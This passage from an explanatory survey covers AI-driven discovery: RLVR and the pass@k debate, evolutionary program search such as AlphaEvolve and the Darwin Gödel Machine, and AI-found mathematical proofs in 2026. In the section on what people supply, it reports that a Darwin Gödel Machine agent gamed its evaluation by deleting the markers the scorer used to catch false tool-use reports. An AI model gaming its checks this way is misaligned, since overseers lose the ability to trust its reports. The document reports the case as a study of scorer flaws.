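The methods have spread well beyond the small group that invented them. Lila Sciences, a startup that aims to automate science with AI and robotic laboratories, reports that researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta and Sakana AI have adopted some of them. Stanley has built a team of nine at Lila since 2025, including Lehman. One member calls quality-diversity algorithms the "bread and butter" of the field. The team's projects include searches for new mRNA drugs and for quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics. The company's September 2026 profile of the team gives no results from either project, so it is stronger evidence that Lila is investing in these methods than that they are succeeding there.

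Laboratory work tests the team's approach in a way that mazes could not, because physical experiments are slower and more expensive than simulations. A simulated robot costs almost nothing to test, so an algorithm can keep thousands of unpromising ones, but an archive full of useless laboratory variants would soon use up the budget. The team is partly addressing this by letting language models suggest which changes are likely to be interesting, an approach that Stanley and Lehman had already tried at OpenAI. Another team member, Joel Simon, is designing software that records the ideas a language model has already proposed and prompts it for different ones. The record serves as an archive that steers the model away from the answers it tends to repeat.

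## Adding an automatic scorer through reinforcement learning and evolutionary search

Most systems that use language models for discovery keep the candidates that score well on a test, whereas novelty search keeps those that differ from earlier ones. Developers can use the scores during training to update the model's weights, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They can also leave the weights fixed and have a program use the scores at run time to choose which outputs to keep and show to the model again. In both cases people choose the objective, so the scorer helps a system find new solutions but doesn't give it new problems.

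### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is a form of post-training for tasks whose answers a program can check. One step works as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, often eight.
2. The scorer gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known one. In programming, it runs the code on a set of tests.
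3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the weights, so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

GRPO, a widely used version, gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success then has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so GRPO weights a single lucky success heavily.

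If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns least from problems beyond its current ability. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in only 0.8% of groups of eight.

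This suggests that RLVR can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. The opposing view is that strengthening many small skills can produce solutions the original model would practically never have found. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out both views and defends the second, arguing that training on solvable subtasks lets a model build chains of reasoning it previously lacked.

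### Base models catch up

Researchers usually test these views with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* samples succeeds. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

and a model's score on a benchmark is the average over the problems.

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems. Training raises that chance to 100% on five of them and lowers it to zero on the other five. Pass@1 then rises from 2% to 50%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, although it can solve fewer of the problems.

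In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. On the competition problems they examined, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't.

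With so many attempts, a model might guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass every test.

They then measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers itself. On two competition problems, it was as likely to write those answers as its own more typical ones. Two problems are a very small sample, but the result fits the sharpening that preference training causes. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did raise pass@k at every *k*. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes existing reasoning easier to sample and that new reasoning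 must come from another source.

### Gains that the average hides

An average can fall even while a model learns to solve some new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early on, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable.

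Chen and colleagues blame the losses on continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and pass@256 is then 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, about 10⁻¹⁵ below 1. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

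When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Unlike GRPO, their algorithm penalizes wrong answers even when every answer in the group is wrong, so the model can learn to avoid its usual mistakes before it has succeeded. A refined version raised pass@256 on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks it did about as well as the base model, so the evidence of new abilities is encouraging but limited.

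Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found a similar trade-off with a smaller model. Training on hard problems alone steadily increased the number of previously unsolved problems that the model could solve in 128 attempts, but over a long run it forgot enough easier ones that its overall pass@128 fell. This could explain why researchers disagree. A model that is already good at mathematics can forget many problems it used to solve, but it solves few problems of an unfamiliar kind to begin with, so there the gains outweigh the losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that training is most likely to harm performance on problems that the base model solves only through repeated sampling.

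Cai and colleagues tried to help the model learn from the unsolved problems. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of the model's ability. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near that limit, and the model trained on those solutions before an ordinary round of GRPO. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

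The result shows that the base model's limit can be raised, but not that reinforcement learning raised it. Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher's solutions can raise it, and Cai and colleagues didn't report how the students performed after learning from the teacher alone. Cai and colleagues' results for ordinary RLVR, without a teacher, are in some ways harder for the skeptics to explain. For one of the five models, Qwen3-8B, it raised pass@256 on all three benchmarks. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than with the teacher.

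### A puzzle with no solutions in the training data

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses no teacher and removes most of the uncertainty about what the model already knew. The researchers started from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no solution in that language could have been in the training data. A model with 4 billion parameters solved no puzzles of one kind in 128 attempts.

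Training with only a pass-or-fail reward failed because no attempt ever passed. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. This improved the model initially, but it soon stopped helping, with full solutions still extremely rare. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model also solved the 100 test puzzles.

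This is the best evidence that RLVR can create an ability, at least in the practical sense that sampling the original model 128 times would not have found it. The result depended on tests that gave partial credit, which a mathematics problem with a single final answer doesn't provide. In a different task, simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of what they had been trained on. They did much worse on cases that called for a qualitatively different solution, which Sun and colleagues relate to Boden's transformational creativity.

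### Choosing among known methods

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods models were taught and came to a more skeptical conclusion. They invented an arithmetic with 11 symbols and trained small models both to apply a series of operations to a starting number and to find the starting number from the result. Some models saw only solutions that worked forward through the operations, some saw only solutions that worked backward, and some saw both. The researchers then trained all the models with reinforcement learning on longer problems.

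| Methods in the examples | Accuracy on longer problems before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

With reinforcement learning, the model that had seen both methods learned within about 40 training steps which one suited which problem. The other models never invented the method they hadn't seen, though the backward-only model's accuracy on problems that suit its method rose from 38.9% to 96.0%.

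Combining skills is harder to classify. In the same study, reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems if its earlier examples had included chains of two. Without those examples it made no progress, even though it could solve each part separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that practicing skills separately isn't enough. Training on problems that combine skills can help models solve longer combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy on three-part problems after reinforcement learning on two-part problems, compared with 40.3% after training without the two-part problems.

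*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve problems with more numbers than those in training and to write expressions with unfamiliar structures. Every Countdown problem already requires the player to combine steps, so this result doesn't conflict with the failures. Together, these experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills, but that the model first needs some examples or tasks that involve combining them.

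### What would tell the two views apart

Part of the dispute is about what "create" means. Under plain sampling, every text has some chance of appearing, so training can only change how likely an answer is. If the base model would have needed 200 attempts to find a solution, training saved some computing time, but if it would have needed 10²⁰, sampling could never have been a practical substitute for training.

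Pass@256 can't distinguish these cases, because a model that solves a problem in 0.3% of its attempts will still fail 256 times in a row 46% of the time. A better experiment would use problems whose solutions cannot be in the training data, involve no teacher, and give the base model many thousands of attempts. It would also track each problem separately, so that forgetting on some problems couldn't hide learning on others. If RLVR only sharpens existing abilities, the base model should eventually produce the same kinds of solution at a measurable rate. If RLVR creates abilities, the base model should keep failing at problems that the trained model solves in a few attempts.

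The Manufactoria experiment comes closest. The base model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 4,000. A much longer run would show whether that chance was 1 in 10,000 or practically zero.

Two studies of models' internals suggest that RLVR changes a model rather little. Nguyen and colleagues found that they could predict an RLVR-trained model's outputs quite accurately by treating the effect of the weight changes as linear. The same method did not work for models trained on written solutions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changes the distribution of outputs without reshaping how the model represents arithmetic errors internally. But small changes add up over a long solution. If a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in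 a million attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

Whichever view is right, someone usually already knows the answers to the training problems. A solution the model finds in training can be new to the model (P-creative) but is seldom new to history (H-creative). To find something nobody knows, a system needs a scorer that can grade an answer without comparing it to a known best answer.

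### One cycle of evolutionary program search

Evolutionary program search, the method behind AlphaEvolve, uses such a scorer at run time. As an example, take the task of fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The scorer rejects overlapping circles and adds up the radii. One cycle has four steps:

1. **Sample parents.** The system draws one or more earlier programs from its archive. It favors high scores but doesn't always take the best. Suppose it draws a program that places 25 equal circles in a grid and squeezes the last one into a gap, for a score of 2.54.
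2. **Edit.** A prompt shows the language model this program and its score, and asks for an improvement. The model might replace the grid with code that starts from a rough arrangement and adjusts every position and radius.
3. **Score.** The scorer runs the new program. If any circles overlap, it rejects the result. Suppose the arrangement is valid and scores 2.60.
4. **Store.** The new program enters the archive with its score, and later cycles can build on it.

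Without some variety in the archive, every parent will soon be a version of the same program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve uses MAP-Elites or "islands" (separate populations) to balance a program's score against differences in features such as its length.

The language model is the variation operator, the part of an evolutionary algorithm that turns parents into offspring. Older algorithms changed programs at random, which usually broke them. A language model has learned from code that people wrote, so its edits usually make some sense. In Sutton's terms, the model supplies the variation, and the scorer and archive supply the evaluation and selective retention.

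### From walking robots to coding agents

Lehman, Stanley and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They evolved Python programs that describe two-dimensional robots built from masses and springs. The scorer measured how far a robot traveled, and a MAP-Elites grid sorted the robots by height, width and mass. The search started from simple hand-written programs and produced hundreds of thousands of programs for working robots. The researchers then used these programs to train a new model that could design a robot for a given terrain.

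Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied the approach to open problems in mathematics in 2023. One problem was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The scorer counted the points. People wrote the main part of the program, which adds points one at a time in order of priority, and the model wrote only the function that sets the priorities.

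FunSearch also worked on online bin packing, where Ono Filho's small models failed to go beyond textbook rules. On one set of test cases with 5,000 items each, a textbook rule used 3.98% more bins than the theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.68% more. FunSearch typically needed around a million samples from the language model, far more than Ono Filho could generate.

AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. It uses stronger models and can edit a whole program instead of a single function. Its best-known early result came from a search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice requires. It also searched for scheduling rules that waste less capacity in a simulation of Google's data centers, and found one that recovers on average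 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. A later section covers mathematical results from AlphaEvolve and other systems.

Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, also from 2025, tried to reduce the number of attempts needed. On the 26-circle problem, it slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's published result after testing only about 150 programs. One of its techniques is to reject, before scoring, any proposed program that is too similar to those in the archive. People still provided the starting program and the scorer.

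The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from researchers at the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI and other institutions, evolves coding agents. Each agent is a program that gives a language model tools for reading and changing software. The system picks an agent from its archive, has it modify its own code, and scores the new agent on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. People supplied the first agent, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents, and the language model itself never changed. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improved agents would have discarded them.

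The newer systems mostly refine the search. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Given the same budgets, it also did better than ShinkaEvolve and the open-source OpenEvolve on 6 of 9 problems. *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a system that adjusts how much it explores according to its recent progress. When a search stalls, the system prompts a language model for new tactics. Removing this feature hurt performance more than removing any other feature the developers tested, on both circle packing and a signal-processing task.

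### What the archive and the model contribute

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tests whether prompting a language model repeatedly can match evolutionary search, using programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. Every method used the same model, scorer and task description, and could request 64 programs per run. The best score barely improved after the first few programs with repeated prompting, but it kept rising with evolution, which used 16 requests for starting programs and 48 for edits. Since the model was the same, the difference came from showing it earlier programs and their results.

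*CoEvoP&R* (2026) separates the contributions of the language model and the iteration in computer chip design. Each method could test 24 candidates in searching for a good objective for a program that places components. Asking a language model for candidates without iterating reduced wiring congestion almost three times as much as evolution with random edits did. Combining the language model with evolution roughly doubled that reduction, so both the model and the iteration contributed substantially on this problem.

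Other experiments removed parts of the memory. In *SimpleEvol* (2026), a system that evolves rules for solving optimization problems, performance fell most when the system no longer kept the best rule found so far. Removing the summaries of earlier attempts also lowered performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine did much worse in a version that had no archive and always modified the latest agent.

How much a language model improves on random changes can depend on how far the search has come. *ReForge* (2026) compares the two in a search for rules that choose the quality of streamed video as new networks appear. After the first stage, ordinary evolutionary search, which uses random changes, was slightly ahead, by 1.770 to 1.756. It found no change big enough to accept in the third and fourth stages, while the language model found one at the fourth stage in every repetition. The language model's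 final lead was small.

A larger model doesn't always help. *LEVI* (2026) removed the large models from a search with a budget of 50 cents and relied on small ones. The average score fell from 63.9 to 57.2 on one task and from 51.6 to 50.2 on another, but rose from 64.7 to 67.4 on a third. With only three runs per task, the rise may be chance. It is also plausible that many cheap attempts sometimes beat a few expensive ones, as long as the scorer can identify the good ones.

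A model's biases can also limit a search. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) describes a search for neural-network designs in which the model originally planned much of each change. When the developers had it do less of the planning, progress was slower at first but greater in the end. They attribute this to the model's bias towards certain designs, which resembles the tendency towards typical answers that makes its metaphors repetitive.

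### What people still supply

These searches depend on the scorer, and writing a good one can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent months discovering constraints they had not stated and adjusting the rewards until the system produced valid solutions. They often learned what they wanted only when they saw results that scored well but were wrong for their purpose.

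A search will also exploit a flaw in the scorer if that is easier than solving the problem. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine asked it to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent found a new way to get a perfect score, which was to remove the markers that the scorer used to detect false reports.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves or their outputs. Nearly all of the papers study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. The survey finds that such systems improve most where the evaluator is most reliable, as with proof checkers and program tests. It treats deciding what is worth evaluating as a separate problem, which a better evaluator doesn't solve.

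## Proofs and algorithms that AI found from a stated problem

Mathematics has many precisely stated questions that nobody has answered. An answer to one of them is new to the world, and a proof checker can verify it. In autumn 2026 AI systems answered many of these questions, including some of the most famous, which makes mathematics the strongest test so far of whether a prompted model can find a new solution.

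Much of the checking uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average computing effort was roughly equal to three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

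Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analyzed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. By OpenAI's count, the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted) and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 78 results were counterexamples, where a search needs to find just one object that breaks a rule. Most of the others were general arguments, which have to cover every case. At the time of the analysis, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof.

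OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Fourteen more needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

One real solution would be enough to show that a prompted model can find something new, so a 6% success rate doesn't count against that claim. A bigger gap in the evidence is that OpenAI released the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained hints. A good hint can supply much of an idea, but it could hardly supply a whole proof, and one of the manuscripts is 199 pages long.

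People had done more of the work earlier in the year. In February OpenAI attempted ten research problems from the First Proof challenge, with its staff interacting manually with the models. The company judged at least five of the ten proofs likely to be correct. In August it announced ten further results. The model found the arguments, and people prepared the manuscripts with its help. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000.

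### What people contributed

The case with the least human help is an algorithm for 3-SAT. This problem gives a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices. According to Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. Under the hypothesis, clever algorithms might reduce the exponent from *n* to a fixed fraction of *n*, but no further.

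*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of the number of variables, *n*, as *n* grows. An exponent of *n*/log₂ *n*, for example, would be a tenth of *n* for 1,024 variables and a twentieth for about a million. Anthropic states that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 "with 14M output tokens and no human input", and that its researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. "No human input" can't include the problem itself, which complexity theorists had formulated and studied for decades. An OpenAI model independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time.

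People had more influence on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to produce 17.4 million lines of Lean. Alpöge guided the approach but says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

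It is hard to tell how much the guidance mattered. In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the same hypothesis. Anthropic reports that the model first tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while he contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going". It found a new lower bound but did not prove the hypothesis.

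A mathematician's guidance may not fully explain the difference between the two attempts, because Alpöge worked months later, possibly with a stronger model and more computing power. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), on the number theorist Frank Calegari's blog, credits Alpöge with unusual skill at "sculpting AI to prove new theorems" and says his success must reflect both this skill and his access to better models and more computing power, in unknown proportions.

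### What was new in the Unique Games proof

The October release also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean certificate. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of *k* values and each constraint links two variables, so that the value of either determines the value of the other. With the values 0 to 9, a constraint might be "*y* is three more than *x*, wrapping around from 9 to 0".

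If all the constraints can hold together, the puzzle is easy to solve by trying each value for the first variable and following the constraints to all the others. The conjecture is that the puzzle becomes extremely hard if even a few constraints have to fail. Given enough possible values, it would be NP-hard to tell puzzles in which 99% of the constraints can hold together from those in which at most 1% can. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.) The same would be true for any other percentages, however close to 100 and 0. As Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarizes it, the problem would be hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

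Researchers usually prove such results by translating a problem already known to be hard into a list of constraints. An important part of the translation is a gadget made of a code and a test. The code replaces one choice among *k* options with a long table of answers. The test compares a few entries to check whether the table encodes a single choice.

In the standard "long code", the table stores the answer to every yes-or-no question about the choice. Three options allow 2³ = 8 questions, such as "Is it option 1 or option 3?", and 20 options allow more than a million. The "short code" keeps only a structured selection of the questions. A noise test picks a question, adds or removes each option with a small probability, and compares the answers before and after. If that probability is 1%, the two answers differ 1% of the time in a genuine encoding. A false table might store "yes" for every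 question that mentions more than half of the options. With many options, its two answers differ about 6% of the time, so the test can distinguish it from a genuine encoding.

Codes and noise tests were thus familiar tools. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, thought the code itself was new. In messages from the night of the release, quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and that this code is built recursively and is neither the long code nor the short code. The paper containing the proof also proves the conjecture's main applications without relying on the conjecture.

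Moshkovitz was giving her first impression of a paper she found impossible to read without AI help. She also complained that it cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule out its use. Others may still find a precedent for the code. But an expert can recognize fairly quickly that a code is not standard, so her judgment is good evidence that the model produced a new idea as well as a new solution. She still suspects there is a more natural proof based on a different code.

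Other proofs in the release depend less on new objects. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in any vertical strip of the region where they might lie, however narrow. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none in that region has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the region. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve (a method of counting numbers by filtering out others), but its stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. In Boden's terms, that is closer to combinational creativity. Yet combining known methods can evidently produce a result that experts did not think possible. Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving this much without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

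Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem does not need a kind of formula that nobody had been able to find. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They wanted to extend this result to fractions by using such a formula to describe the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof relies instead on two other new results from the same release.

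### Were the answers already in the data?

A proof may be correct and new to the public but still come from somebody's unpublished work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid equations. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on the problem with Alpöge for a year, and they had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. A comment in the LessWrong thread *anaguma's Shortform* relays Buckmaster's concern that OpenAI's model might have been trained on those sessions. If it was, the solution is much weaker evidence that the model can find new ideas.

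This explanation works less well for results that contradicted expert opinion, because few people draft proofs of statements they believe to be false. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in the textbook way takes about *n*³ operations, and researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. In November an OpenAI model proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often been extremely confident that it was 2. The faster method behind this result came from the October release and takes a completely different approach from earlier record-setting methods. The release also answered a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

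A model that only repeated the views in its training data would have given the experts' guesses. The published literature contained definitions and partial results that the model could use. The 3-SAT paper has 92 references, on subjects as different as satisfiability and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. But nobody had drawn the conclusion from this material, and drawing it took an enormous amount of computation. Finzi and colleagues' reply to the information-theoretic objection allows for this kind of novelty.

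Separate systems have also proved the same theorem in what look like different ways. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which says that a certain formula, the permanent, can't be calculated efficiently by additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof shows the calculation needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)) steps, and OpenAI's at least exp(Ω(log^(5/4) *n*)). If both models had recalled the same proof, the bounds should have matched.

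### Are these models still "prompted"?

For most of the October results, nobody gave the model a second prompt after seeing its first answer, so in that sense it was only prompted. But it had also been post-trained, and it produced a long chain of reasoning before it answered. Some of the systems could run programs or use a proof checker.

In the 3-SAT run, the model generated fourteen million tokens from a single prompt. That is roughly ten million words, or about a hundred long books. The algorithm takes up only a tiny part of that, so the model must have tried many approaches and dropped most of them. Anthropic's August experiment with the zeta function went further, because Claude ran an outer loop of its own, deciding what to ask its copies and which answers to keep. The copies ran 2,400 shell commands and thousands of numerical checks, and they refereed one another's work. Before reporting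 the result, Claude had copies search for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch, and check 54 papers for earlier discoveries of it.

These results refute the claim that a model can only return what its training data and prompt already contain, at least for solutions. They don't refute Sutton's argument, because it exempts models that evaluate their own output as they run. But they suggest that a language model can do much of this evaluation within one long answer.

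The companies have not published comparisons that remove post-training, long reasoning or tools one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. It would be informative to give the base model the same 4,000 problems and the same number of tokens, and use Lean to identify any correct proofs. If the base model solved almost none of the problems, much of the success would be due to the later training.

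### Chosen problems and checkable answers

People chose the problems, and a well-chosen problem contains a lot of information. The statement of a famous conjecture reflects decades of work, including definitions, special cases and failed attempts, and it gives a solver a target. Even a rumor can help solvers choose a target. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that a rumor of somebody working on a problem can now set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort to flatten it". *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI system's 2026 proof of a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published in 2009.

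The solutions are new even though people posed the problems. Human mathematicians also spend much of their time on questions that others posed, and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a discovery even though Fermat had stated the theorem. But the results are not evidence that a model would have thought of the questions.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. In most other work, no program can determine whether an answer is right, so a model may produce good and bad answers that nobody can quickly tell apart. Checking matters even within mathematics. OpenAI initially thought its proof of the second First Proof problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. A historian or policy analyst who asks a model for a new theory has no equivalent of Lean to check it with. The 2026 results are therefore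 little evidence of how often a model's new ideas would be good in such fields, although a model that can find mistakes in its own long arguments might do better there too.

### Solving and understanding

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. A difficult problem is valuable partly because people develop new concepts and methods while solving it. If a machine gives the answer without an explanation that people can follow, they lose some of that benefit.

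The October papers gave them some support. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited mathematicians to help rewrite OpenAI's papers, because the papers can be hard to understand and can omit relevant citations. Hexagon, the site that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, lists the extent of human understanding as "some parts". In *The Singularity*, Woit (2026) complains that most of the new mathematics arrives as vast amounts of Lean code that people can't read.

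People and machines can shorten such proofs afterwards. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler refutations within days. By November 25, the 17.4-million-line proof about the Riemann hypothesis also had a 76,000-line version. That is still far too long to count as an explanation, but it suggests that the first proof a model finds can be much more complicated than necessary.

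The medallists question the value of the solutions, not their novelty. Their objection still matters for open-endedness, because mathematicians who can't follow a proof can't learn from it, just as the mouse in Hughes and colleagues' example can't learn from aircraft designs. Moshkovitz is more optimistic, writing that there is "a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

### Questions and concepts from an AI

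An AI that proves a long theorem has to pose smaller questions along the way. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem needed two other new theorems. In the August experiment, Claude was trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis and produced a bound that Sumner had not asked for. But these questions served a goal that people had set. None of the autumn's major results answers a question that an AI posed and mathematicians then took up for its own sake.

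There is better evidence of new concepts. The code in the Unique Games proof is a new mathematical object, and researchers may find other uses for it. Leech and colleagues report that four other papers in the same release and at least one outside paper had already built on the result about zeros of the zeta function. That shows the result is useful, but a lasting concept would have to help people think about problems beyond the one it was made for, and a few months is too short to judge that.

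The most interesting candidate is a set of solutions to a long list of major problems in number theory, which Alpöge announced in December 2026 (quoted by Woit). Alpöge wrote that "the key thing searched for and eventually found was the right definition", after which everything else was ready. If one definition really made this whole family of solutions reachable, it would come close to meeting Cao and Yang's standard for a concept that changes the frame.

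The origin of the definition is less clear. Alpöge adds that number theorists had all felt that something like it must exist, so a human may have decided to look for it even if the model found it. Woit could not find the definition in any form when he wrote about the announcement on December 8. Mathematicians can't tell whether it is a lasting concept or a device that works only inside these proofs until they can read it and try it on their own problems.

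## Loops that generate their own objectives

In the mathematical work of autumn 2026, AI systems solved problems that people had chosen. An outer loop can also generate the next problem, as long as it has a way to identify problems worth attempting. Researchers built such loops before language models could suggest tasks, and the best-known one trains simulated robots to walk.

### Inventing obstacle courses

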